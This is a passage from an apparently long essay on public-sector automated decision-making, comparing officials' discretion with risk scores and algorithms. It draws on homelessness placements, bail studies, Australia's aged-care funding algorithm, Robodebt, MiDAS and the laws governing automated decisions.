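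If Zacka is right, a test that gives officials a moral dilemma and asks for a decision will overestimate them, just as a test that marks the unusual cases may overestimate a language model. But his fieldwork does not show how common these outlooks are. He also thinks offices can resist them, partly by keeping staff with different outlooks who challenge one another.

### Caseworkers who departed from the usual pattern

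Some evidence suggests that officials choose their exceptions well. In *Discretionary Trees*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2023) studied 12,546 placements in homelessness services in St. Louis between 2007 and 2014. The city had no formula for placements at the time, so there was no written rule to compare caseworkers' decisions with. Instead, the researchers trained a decision tree, at most four questions deep, to predict where caseworkers would send each household, and treated its predictions as the caseworkers' usual rule.

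About three-quarters of the placements matched the tree's predictions. Among the rest were 688 households that the tree would have sent to an emergency shelter but that caseworkers placed in better-supported transitional housing. Another 749 went to a shelter when the tree predicted transitional housing. For each household, Pokharel and colleagues estimated the benefit of the better placement as

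benefit = P(return to homelessness after shelter) − P(return after transitional housing)

They then compared each group with 1,000 random groups of the same size, drawn from households that the tree had given the same prediction. The 688 households that caseworkers moved up stood to benefit more than the random groups did. The 749 that caseworkers moved down lost no more than the random groups did. Caseworkers had never seen these estimates, so they seem to have recognised from experience whom the extra support would help.

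The evidence is limited because the benefits are another model's predictions, and what looks like discretion may partly be the tree's mistakes or a shortage of beds. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel and colleagues found that caseworkers moved fewer households down after places in transitional housing had opened up. The odds of such a move were 19% lower when the previous week had one standard deviation more departures, or about four more.

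The caseworkers were also consistent enough that a more complex model could predict their placements very well (AUC of about 0.94 out of 1). But consistent decisions can still be unfair. The short tree generally predicted transitional housing for low-income men if they were under 23 or had called the hotline before, but for women mainly if they were under 19. Pokharel and colleagues suggest that men may have had more health and addiction problems, which could justify some of the difference.

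It is also debatable whether the households that benefited most should have come first. Caseworkers mostly made exceptions for less vulnerable households. In its guidance, the federal government asked agencies to put vulnerable people first, but funders also judged agencies by how many people stayed housed. After the study period, US policy required vulnerability scores. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025) describes how Los Angeles used a score from 0 to 17 to rank people for housing, until researchers and the community found that it favoured White clients and did not measure vulnerability accurately. A caseworker who departed from that score might have been correcting its errors, but the St. Louis records predate the scores, so researchers cannot use them to test this.

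Research on child welfare offers more direct evidence that staff can correct a tool. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, cites two studies in which caseworkers' overrides improved accuracy and may have reduced racial disparities. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that hotline staff were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Cheng and colleagues (2022) found a gap of 9 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children whose cases staff sent for investigation. The algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 points.

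But correcting a tool takes time and some courage. Pokharel and colleagues cite interviews in which child-welfare workers admitted to following scores against their better judgement because their organisation pressured them. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, based on two years of fieldwork at one agency, describes caseworkers repairing procedures that algorithms had disrupted, on top of their usual work. One simple tool did help families there, but the agency had to invest heavily in training and support for its use.

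### Judges who overrule a risk score

Good results in child welfare do not show that every official should make the final decision. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention, but judges could override it for any reason. They overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

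A judge who overrides the algorithm may want to release more people, which would not show that she predicts badly. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been arrested again had she released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

This again required estimating how people in jail would have behaved if released. Assuming the best and then the worst about them would only have shown that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm. But cases reached judges almost at random, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given score. Angelova and colleagues could therefore use the trend across judges to estimate what would have happened if a judge had released everyone below that score.

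Overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% could have done at least as well by overriding it at random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm. A ban on overrides, like the one Australia has introduced for aged-care assessments, would have prevented both the harmful overrides and the useful ones.

The better judges had about as much experience as the others, but far fewer had worked in law enforcement. They said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and defendants' finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became stricter with low-risk defendants after another defendant committed a serious violent offence while on release, although that vivid case gave them almost no information about the next defendant.

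These judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. They seldom asked questions at the hearing, although being able to ask them is a person's main advantage over a form. The study therefore tests how well judges improve on a score by reading a file. It shows little about a caseworker who telephones the woman who "had to leave" and asks why. Bail law in that city also gave judges a single measurable aim, whereas the housing office has several.

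In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, however, showing judges a risk score did not make their decisions about cash bail more accurate. Replacing the judges with the score, or with a language model, would have made the decisions less accurate. The language model was much weaker than those of late 2026, but the result for the score is a reason not to assume that every pretrial algorithm is more accurate than every court.

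### Blame, and advice that officials already agree with

Officials also consider who will take the blame. The economist Alex Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in only some cases. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient bail 30% to 40% more common, perhaps because judges expected less blame for a mistake if their decision matched the algorithm's recommendation. But judges did not follow the advice equally, and lenient recommendations widened the gap in bail decisions between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores.

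Public scrutiny can make judges more cautious. Angelova and colleagues found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) that judges seeking re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, then returned to their usual rate. Misconduct hardly changed, so the extra caution seems to have achieved little.

Riley found similar motives among pretrial officers, who calculate risk scores and advise judges. She interviewed 74 people who worked in or around the pretrial system, 48 of them in Virginia. One officer recommended against releasing people charged with rape because he did not want the blame if they offended again and preferred to let the judge overrule him. Another changed answers about employment and drug use to see whether the recommendation would change, and sometimes kept the new answers. Virginia asks officers to override no more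 than 15% of recommendations, but some avoid the limit by adding written comments for the judge.

Not all of these interventions were self-protective. One officer described a defendant charged with arson who had no criminal record, which the tool counted in favour of release. The officer thought the lack of a record left too much unknown in such an unusual case, and recommended release with a supervised community plan. Riley agrees that officers' judgement can help when a case combines features that rarely occur together in the training data.

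Officials may also accept advice mainly when it agrees with what they already think. *‘Just like I thought’* tested a mock predictive policing system on Dutch police officers, who trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their intuition. Explaining the recommendations made no difference. Relying on intuition in this way would help officers with good instincts reject some faulty advice, but it would also lead prejudiced officers to reject advice that might have corrected their prejudice.

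In other experiments, people assessed teachers with the help of a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. They did not defer to the algorithm more than to the expert. But they tended to accept a prediction of poor performance, from either source, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. So a person who reviews a program's decisions may add a bias that the program lacks, even if that person doesn't trust machines too much.

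There is less evidence on how officials respond to language models. In the Colorado trial by Magesh and colleagues, adjudicators without a model's draft questions did as well as those who had them. But an official might respond very differently to a proposed verdict with a persuasive explanation than to suggested questions.

### What an average comparison can hide

Consistency matters most when many cases are alike, the file contains the relevant facts and everyone agrees on the aim. Checking whether a tenant has lived somewhere for twelve months fits this description, and a bail decision made from a report comes fairly close. Officials have more to contribute when the decisive fact may emerge only in conversation, or when several aims conflict. Asylum decisions need both consistency and attention to the applicant, because the result should not depend on which judge hears the case and the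 applicant's account is often central.

Most offices handle a mixture of cases, so an average is hard to interpret. Suppose a program decides 1,000 housing applications and a caseworker overrides 180 of its decisions. Twenty of those overrides concern unusual cases, like that of the man on the narrowboat.

| Type of case | Overrides | Program's errors corrected | New errors introduced | Effect on total errors |
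|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 160 | 60 | 100 | 40 more |
| Unusual | 20 | 15 | 5 | 10 fewer |
| All | 180 | 75 | 105 | 30 more |

The caseworker improved the decisions in unusual cases, but a researcher who studied all 180 overrides together would conclude that she raised the error rate by 3 percentage points, and a manager might then take away her power to overrule the program. The office would do better to let her keep that power for unusual cases and discourage her from using it in ordinary ones, provided that somebody can tell the two apart.

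Counting errors also treats a week's delay and a forced return to a violent home as equal. Pokharel and colleagues' *Budgeting Discretion* shows why this matters when officials can make only a limited number of overrides. Their model assumes that a caseworker knows how much good each override would do and must decide whether to use one now or save it. With two cases left and one override, she should use it on the first case only if the gain exceeds the average gain she expects from the second.

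Suppose an override gains 1 unit of welfare in nine cases out of ten, and 91 units in the tenth, where it prevents a disaster. The average gain is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 91 = 10

If an override in the first case would gain 1, she should wait, even though an override in the second will probably gain only 1 as well. She would have little reason to wait if every override gained about the same amount. A caseworker who saves her exceptions for people like the woman who fled may therefore override the program only a few times a year, and a manager who looked only at the number of overrides could easily conclude that the office no longer needed her judgement.

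## Removing officials' power to overrule an automated result

Until 1 November 2025, a clinical assessor decided how much help an older person in Australia got at home. An algorithm now sets the level of support, and assessors may not change the result, even when the algorithm plainly does not suit the applicant.

### How answers become a funding level

Pearls and Irritations' *Aged care assessments need experts not algorithms* describes the old system, in which a specialist assessor gathered information about the applicant and used clinical judgement to approve a Home Care Package. These packages had four levels. The new programme, Support at Home, has eight ongoing levels as well as short-term classes such as end-of-life care, according to the Department of Health and Aged Care's *Support at Home claims and payments business rules guidance* (2025). When the programme began, yearly funding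 ranged from about A$11,000 at the lowest level to about A$78,000 at the highest.

An assessor still interviews each applicant, for up to three hours if the person's needs are complex, and enters the answers in software called the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm converts the answers into a funding level, and another assigns a priority category. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* calls the funding algorithm "rules-based".

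The assessor can also type notes in free text. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, officials told a Senate hearing in April 2026 that these notes help the assessor write a support plan but do not enter the algorithm. In effect,

funding level = f(answers to the set questions)

Two people who give the same answers get the same level, whatever the assessor wrote about them. That makes the tool consistent, but a fact with no matching question cannot change the result. The woman who fled violence had the same problem with a housing form that had no space for her reason.

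An official called an assessment delegate then makes the formal decision. Senator David Pocock asked what this official was for if the delegate could not change the result. Julia Atkinson, an assistant secretary in the health department, replied that the assessor's decision "is to run the algorithm" and that the delegate checks whether the assessor has filled in the tool properly.

The health policy researcher Hal Swerissen argues in Aged Care Insite that this leaves too little room for error. The tool combines 11 established questionnaires, each with its own error rate, and the errors compound. If each questionnaire had a 5% chance of giving a wrong score, independently of the others, the chance of at least one wrong score would be

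1 − 0.95¹¹ ≈ 43%

The true rates may be quite different, and many wrong scores would cancel each other out or leave the funding level unchanged. But an assessor who has just spent three hours with someone is in a good position to notice when the total looks wrong.

### Why the government removed the override

In 2022, assessors tried an early version of the tool on actors playing older people, and they could override its results. HelloCare (2026) reports that officials had told assessors they would keep this power, then removed it without public consultation or an announcement. Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the tool, called the final system a betrayal of what the group had intended.

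The department told the Senate that the government made the decision before the 2024–25 budget. Greg Pugh, a senior department official, defended it on grounds of consistency and fairness. He said that under the old system, people with similar clinical needs received very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Nationally, assessors approved roughly 20% to 25% of packages at the highest level, but in some jurisdictions they approved as many as 60% at that level. In his view, some people also got more than they needed, which contributed to A$4 billion of unspent package funds.

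These are serious reasons, as the asylum judges in San Francisco show. An older person's care should not depend on which assessor is free. But Pugh's figures are weaker evidence than the asylum figures, because nobody assigned applicants to regions at random. One region may have older or sicker applicants, or fewer relatives who can help. Money can also go unspent because no local provider has staff to send.

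Even if assessors' habits caused the whole gap, the government could have let assessors depart from the algorithm with written reasons, published how often each organisation did so, and investigated the outliers. These steps would have been milder than a ban. Most judges in Angelova and colleagues' bail study did worse than the algorithm, which makes a ban look more reasonable, but those judges generally had not interviewed the defendants, whereas an aged-care assessor has interviewed the applicant.

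The ban also left much of the discretion with assessors, who still choose the answers and conduct about 24% of assessments by telephone. If an applicant can wash himself only on good days, an assessor who expects the algorithm to give him too little funding could score him by his bad days, much as one of Riley's pretrial officers adjusted his answers. If some assessors do this and others refuse, applicants' funding will again depend on who assesses them, and their files will no longer show why.

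### Complaints and reviews

One of the applicants was Graham Crossan, who has motor neurone disease, a progressive illness that weakens the muscles. HelloCare (2026) reports that he and his wife expected a reassessment to give him the highest level of care at home. Instead, they learned by letter that he was not eligible for any more support. He is over 65, so he could not get help from the national disability scheme either.

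His illness makes his case unusual. What many older people can do today is a fair guide to what they will be able to do over the next few months, but someone with motor neurone disease may lose an ability within weeks, so accurate answers can be out of date before the help arrives. MND Australia, a patients' organisation, called for an examination of the algorithm itself as well as the complaints about it in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026).

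By the April hearing, the department had registered about 800 requests for review since November. A television report on Dailymotion compares this with fewer than 200 in the whole of 2024–25. The department had finalised 181 reviews and changed the decision in 24, or 13%. Aged Care Guide gives later figures:

| Outcome of review | Number |
|---|---|
| Affirmed | 92 |
| Varied or set aside | 132 |
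| Withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |

Reviewers changed the decision in 24% of these 541 cases, but in 59% of the 224 where they either affirmed or changed it. A minister defending the tool could correctly cite the lower percentage, and a critic the higher one. Neither percentage is the tool's error rate, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a good case, and the counts do not show whether a changed decision began with a wrong answer on the form, a flaw in the algorithm or a decline in the person's health.

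The department's explanation was that assessors had entered the wrong information, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. In June 2026 it began to let assessors correct such mistakes, but not the result itself. This does not help people who are allotted too little help even though all their answers are accurate.

### The Ombudsman's findings and the political response

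The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about Australian federal agencies, published a report on the tool on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably and that public information did not adequately explain how answers led to results. The department had also not complied with two recommendations from an earlier royal commission into automated welfare debts. These concerned explaining automated decisions and offering review, and having a body to audit the decisions.

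The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman said it was unclear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce the results. As evidence of testing, the department cited 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it had used to revise the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Even many good tests of the questions would not show that the final formula gives the right funding, or that it is safe to use when nobody can overrule it.

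The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's clinical results were right or establish how many people had received a wrong one. Its case for an override therefore rests on the lack of any way to correct an error, however rare errors may be.

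Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokesperson, had already introduced a bill in June to restore the override. Egan (2026) reports in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that it passed the Senate against the governing Labor party's votes. It then stalled after Labor moved to shut down debate, according to another report in Aged Care Insite.

The aged-care minister, Sam Rae, promised a different form of human oversight. In *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026), he said he expected assessment organisations to escalate "a very small number of cases" that the tool did not capture neatly. He did not expect families to be able to do so. The government plans to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027 and publish an independent review of the algorithms in the first half of that year.

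In late November a Senate committee also recommended letting clinicians override the algorithm, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) says the committee's interim report called for immediate legislation and linked flawed scoring to delays that push people into hospital or residential care too early. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate Inquiry* (2026) had raised a similar worry but also named other causes, including long waits, higher prices and the contributions older people must pay. Even a perfect algorithm would therefore not prevent all of this harm.

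The difference between these proposals matters most to someone like Crossan. Under the Ombudsman's proposal, a delegate who thought Crossan's level was wrong could change it before the letter reached him. Under the minister's, an assessment organisation would first have to decide that his case was exceptional enough to send on.

### Why the tool is weak evidence about language models

The tool in the Australian case is a rules-based system, which cannot reflect on anything. Before November 2025, an assessor could consider what the funding was for and choose a level accordingly. The government removed that step without adding anything that could do the same. The case therefore shows what can happen when an office removes judgement, but very little about what would happen if a capable AI model exercised it.

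A language model could have used the assessor's notes. It might have flagged that an applicant's illness was advancing quickly and that his answers would soon be out of date. Tests like Afane and colleagues' on incomplete unemployment claims would be needed to show whether it would do so reliably. Under present Australian law, even a perfect model would not change the funding level, because the law gives nobody the power to act on its output.

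The department could measure the value of the override without changing anyone's funding. Before running the algorithm, each assessor would record the level she would choose. A panel of clinicians would then judge a sample of the cases in which her level differed from the algorithm's, without knowing which was which. The department could also give a language model the same files, with their notes. This would show whether assessors' departures from the algorithm improve decisions or mostly bring back the old regional differences, and whether a model's departures are any better.

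### Robodebt

The royal commission investigated automated welfare debts raised under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that accused people of having been overpaid benefits. Compliance officers used to look into mismatches between people's reported earnings and their tax records before raising a debt. From 2015, the scheme relied increasingly on a calculation that spread a person's yearly earnings, taken from the tax office, evenly over 26 fortnights and treated the average as what the person had earned while on benefits.

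Suppose a student worked for ten fortnights at A$1,300 each, then claimed benefits for the other 16 and truthfully reported no earnings. Her average was

(10 × 1,300) / 26 = A$500 per fortnight

The calculation implied that she had concealed A$500 in each of the 16 fortnights, or A$8,000 in all. She could disprove this with payslips, sometimes years old, but if she could not find them, the debt usually stood.

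Averaging assumed steady earnings, so it did not work for people whose earnings went up and down, such as casual workers and students. Such people are common among benefit claimants. A compliance officer who had looked at a few payslips would have recognised the problem immediately.

The government took more than four years to correct the scheme. Members of an appeals tribunal began to reject averaged debts in 2017, but each ruling settled only one person's case, and the department neither appealed nor changed its method. The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019 and announced refunds in May 2020. By then, the scheme had raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

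### MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan began using a system called MiDAS to find fraud in unemployment claims. It compared claimants' reports with employers' reports. If the two differed, the system could send the claimant a questionnaire. If it received no satisfactory answer, it could find the claimant guilty of fraud without any staff member looking at the case. The penalty could be four times the money in dispute.

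MiDAS could not recognise innocent explanations. An employer might have made a mistake, or spread a payment over the wrong weeks. A claimant who had found work might no longer be checking the online account where the questionnaire was sent. MiDAS treated a failure to reply much as it treated guilt, but a person reading the file could have telephoned to ask what had happened.

Michigan stopped issuing fully automatic fraud findings in 2015. The state reviewed about 22,000 of them and found that 93% were wrong. It agreed to a US$20 million settlement only in 2022, nine years after the system had started. A later review found that about 44% of the fraud findings in which a person had taken some part were also wrong. Those cases may have differed from the automatic ones, so the gap between 93% and 44% does not measure how much people helped. But the 44% error rate shows that adding a member of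 staff to a bad process is not enough to make it safe.

### Override, escalation, appeal and published exceptions

An office that automates decisions has several ways to correct them. Who has to notice the error, and when, differs a good deal:

| Remedy | Who has to notice the problem | When it can help |
|---|---|---|
| Override | The official who handles the case | Before the decision takes effect |
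| Escalation | The system or an official, who passes the case on | Before the decision |
| Appeal | The applicant | After the decision |
| Published exception | Whoever writes the rules | Before the case arrives |

Appeals take an office the least work of these, since it can wait for complaints. But an applicant has to suspect an error before she can complain. Someone who receives level 3 funding may not know that her answers should have led to level 5. If she does appeal, she has to manage with too little help while she waits. HelloCare gives 90 days as the period for an aged-care appeal, which is a long time for someone with motor neurone disease. The woman who fled may have to leave the refuge before anyone reads her appeal.

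Suppose an algorithm gives 1,000 people too little. If 40% suspect a mistake, half of those can face an appeal, and 60% of the appeals succeed, the number who get the right result is

1,000 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 120

The office's records would show 200 appeals, 80 of which failed, and nothing about the other 800 people. A low number of appeals is therefore poor evidence that a system works, especially when its users are ill or frightened.

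Alkhatib and Bernstein proposed showing people the similar cases a system matched them with, to help them recognise when it has misjudged them. If YouTube had shown a transgender creator that its software had grouped her video with pornography, she would have known immediately what had gone wrong. The woman in the housing case might see that a classifier had matched her with people who moved in order to claim, and reply that she had moved for her safety. If her case were so unusual that none of the matches resembled it, that would also be useful evidence.

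The proposal needs some adapting for a rules-based system, which does not match people with past cases. Australia's department could instead publish invented but realistic profiles of people at each funding level, which would avoid exposing anyone's medical history. But the comparison only helps find errors, so somebody still has to read the woman's reply and have the authority to act on it. A frail applicant may also need help making the comparison.

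Published exceptions are better for people who would never complain. If the rules set a minimum funding level for anyone diagnosed with motor neurone disease, people who didn't know the exception existed would benefit too. But the people writing the rules can only list cases they foresee, and they wouldn't have listed the man on the narrowboat until an office had already dealt with somebody like him.

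Escalation can work for cases that nobody foresaw, if somebody recognises them in time. It also brings similar cases together, so a specialist who sees ten applicants with the same illness in a month may realise that the rule needs changing, while ten assessors who each see one may not. In Australia's plan, officials have said in advance how few cases they expect to be referred, so an assessment organisation that wants to stay on good terms with the department will be slow to refer a doubtful one. A broader route for referrals can overwhelm the reviewing staff with false alarms.

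Letting officials override an automated result is the quickest remedy and requires no effort from the applicant, but it brings back some of the inconsistency that led governments to automate. The software also has to allow it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) investigated why officials had not put a change in welfare law into practice. The International Ombudsman Institute's summary, *AUSTRALIA* (2025), reports that automatic decisions had cancelled people's income support without regard to their circumstances. If Parliament restores the aged-care override, the department will need to give delegates a field for entering a different level and a reason, and enough time to use it.

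The remedies work better together. For aged care, a sensible combination would be published exceptions for illnesses the tool is known to handle badly, and an override with written reasons for everything else. Managers could refer large departures to a second clinician and compare how often each assessor overrides the tool, which would keep much of the consistency the government wanted. People whom these safeguards missed could still appeal. Staff would also have to take a complaint seriously enough to recheck the result, which is the theme of the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025).

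### Food assistance in the United States

The US takes nearly the opposite approach to Australia's in SNAP, its food-benefit programme. States run the programme, and federal law requires them to use public employees hired on merit to certify that a household qualifies. The US Department of Agriculture, which oversees SNAP, has applied this requirement to automation. Software may collect documents, answer routine questions or check a calculation, but one of these employees must decide whether the household is eligible.

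On paper, states that use AI on food-assistance cases in 2026 have to leave the decision to staff. How much judgement this preserves depends on the office. A caseworker who has two minutes to approve what the software has prepared legally makes the decision, but she may have little more influence than an Australian delegate. Reviewers can assess this by checking how often staff change a proposed result, whether they read the documents behind it, and what happens to them if they slow the queue.

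Financial pressure may lead states to rely on the software. Under a budget law passed in 2025, states with high payment error rates must pay part of the cost of benefits from the 2028 fiscal year. The payment error rate counts households that received too much or too little, but not those that a state wrongly turned away. Federal reviewers measure those separately, without the same financial penalty. A state that chose an AI tool to lower its payment error rate could therefore favor one that is strict with applicants whose eligibility is in doubt, and a caseworker who approved such an applicant against the tool's advice would be risking the state's money.

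## Authority to decide and the duty to answer for it

In the US food-benefit programme, a public employee must decide whether a household qualifies, and a state could not avoid this requirement by showing that its software was more accurate. A language model that judged as well as a good caseworker would ask the woman who "had to leave" why she left, and would waive the residence condition for the woman who fled if the scheme allowed it. The council would still need to know whether the law lets software make the decision, and who would answer for a wrong one.

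### Policies that leave room for exceptions

When a statute gives a public body discretion, English common law forbids the body to "fetter" it, meaning to bind itself to a fixed rule that no applicant can argue against. The leading case is *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971). The government could pay firms grants towards new equipment, but its policy was to pay nothing for items that cost less than £25 each. British Oxygen, which had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each, challenged the policy.

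The House of Lords ruled against British Oxygen. Lord Reid accepted that a large authority with many similar applications would develop a policy so precise that it amounted to a rule. He had no objection, provided the authority was "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say". The officials had listened to the company before refusing its application.

If the law lets the council make exceptions to its residence condition, the council cannot rely on a program that only compares an applicant's four months of residence with the required twelve and gives applicants no way to raise anything else. If Parliament itself had fixed the twelve months, the council would have no discretion to fetter, and the same program could be lawful. Fettering is a weaker objection to a language model that reads applicants' letters, because the model can take in new information. But the council could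 still fetter its discretion through the model's instructions, for example by telling it never to waive the condition without a police report.

*Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, which is about Canadian law, makes a deeper objection. It treats discretion as a duty to decide by forming an opinion on the facts of the particular case. A program that follows fixed instructions fetters the discretion, and one that varies at random is arbitrary, so neither exercises it, even if the results look like an official's. This argument draws on Alkhatib and Bernstein's claim that an algorithm's boundaries are set in advance, which is less true of language models. The argument about commitment still applies, because a legislature that leaves a question open expects somebody on the front line to settle what the law means on that question and to take responsibility for the effects on people.

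The article does not object to algorithms as tools. In its example, a program reads dog-adoption forms and recommends approval, rejection or a closer look. An employee then checks the rest of each form for any reason to disagree. She keeps her discretion, but she could lose it if her managers set a pace she could meet only by accepting the recommendations.

### Whether a decision needs a mind

A case in the Federal Court of Australia, *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), raised the more basic question of whether there is a decision at all if nobody has made up their mind. Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million in tax and interest, and asked the tax office to waive the interest of about A$335,000. An officer typed details into a template system, which generated and sent a letter that he had not read. In the letter, the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43, including interest,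 by the end of January 2015. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The office later maintained that it had never decided to waive the interest.

All three judges thought the letter naturally read as saying that this payment would settle the whole debt. Two of them still ruled against Pintarich. They held that a decision required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and that the officer had reached no conclusion about the interest. He had wrongly believed he lacked the authority to waive so much.

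Justice Kerr dissented, writing that the usual idea of a decision "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past" because automated systems already made decisions without human thought. He would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would understand the letter as a decision. Otherwise, an agency could disown a letter by saying its officer meant something else. Pintarich's attempt to take the case to the High Court failed, according to Legalwise Seminars' *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*.

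The ruling is narrower than it first appears. It concerned a person who used a template rather than a program that decided alone, and the majority accepted that their general statement might not suit every issue. They also thought such a mix-up would be rare. *Deliberation and automation* argues that the courts need a flexible, modern reading of "decision".

Requiring a human mind can hurt the applicants it seems to protect, and Pintarich lost because of it. Suppose the woman who fled reads in a letter generated by the council's model that she will get her grant, and she signs a lease. If the council then changes its mind, she will want the letter to count as a decision, and the council will argue that it doesn't because nobody had thought about her case.

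### Statutes that let a program decide

Legislatures can avoid this problem by treating a program's output as the decision of a named official. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. Australia had 46 such provisions by 2024, according to *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026). The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) tells Australian officials that a system needs express legislative authority to make a decision under a statute, and that the law must identify, by position or title, a natural person who is ultimately responsible.

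Section 35a, added to Germany's administrative procedure act in 2017, lets an authority issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion here is a choice about what to do once the legal conditions are met, such as whether to waive a requirement. A margin of assessment covers judgements about whether a vague condition is met, such as an examiner's view of a candidate's work, which courts review only lightly. The second condition depends on the type of decision, so it would exclude even a model that granted every waiver correctly.

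Section 31a of the tenth book of Germany's Social Code sets a different rule for social benefits. It allows full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the particular case, and it requires the authority to consider relevant facts that the automated process would miss. This rule suits the housing case better because the woman's letter would be such a reason, but a person or system would still have to notice the letter.

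Australia went beyond the German limit in August 2026, when its parliament passed a law on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. The law lets the head of the agency that runs the scheme arrange for a computer program to take actions that involve exercising discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. Brennan and colleagues know of no earlier Australian law that expressly allowed the automation of discretion.

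The power is less radical than those words suggest. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) explains that the head of the agency must first write a decision tree. The tree sets out the circumstances in which the answer is always yes and those in which it is always no, and a person decides every other case. Each circumstance must be objective enough for a program to detect. For example, a program might approve cheap equipment that is on an approved list and consistent with the person's plan. So the agency head exercises the discretion in advance, much as Bovens and Zouridis's system designers did, and a language model would have no authority to weigh a case itself.

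If the housing office used such a tree, the man on the narrowboat would probably reach a person, because no branch would fit him. The woman who fled might not, because her four months would match a branch marked "always no" unless the person who wrote the tree had thought of people like her.

Brennan and colleagues criticised the original bill. Every example of automation in its memorandum was a rejection, though the equipment example in the revised memorandum is an approval. They wanted a general ban on automating discretion, except where automation clearly benefited the person. They also objected that only the head of the agency could replace a program's result. The government agreed to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for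 Future Generations) Bill* (2026).

Australia has no general law on automated decisions by government, although the Robodebt royal commission recommended considering one in 2023. A public consultation ended in January 2025, and in 2026 the Attorney-General was given the task of developing a framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The department was still consulting in September 2026, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026). Chaney had introduced her own bill to give people the power to override computer-generated decisions, including those in aged care, but the government was unlikely to support it. A smaller change takes effect on 10 December 2026. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* explains that privacy policies may then have to describe how automated processes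 use personal information in decisions that significantly affect people, even where a person makes the final decision.

### Data protection in the EU and Britain

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. The second exception matters most to public offices. A parliament could pass a law allowing a model to award housing grants, so Article 22 does not give people a general right to a human decision.

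An agency might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the program proposes. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA scored people on how likely they were to repay their debts, and a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a housing model's recommendation could count as an automated decision if caseworkers almost always followed it.

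In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of circumstances in which automated decisions are allowed. A company could then rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The exception for decisions authorised by law would remain.

Britain has gone further with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the British version of Article 22 with four new articles that apply from 5 February 2026 (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). The table compares the two systems.

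| | EU | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Prohibited, with exceptions | Allowed, with safeguards |
| The same decision, using health data or other sensitive categories | Prohibited, with narrower exceptions | Restricted, with exceptions |
| Safeguards for the person | Human intervention, a chance to comment and a right to contest, or those in the law that authorises the decision | Information about the decision, a chance to comment, human intervention and a right to contest |

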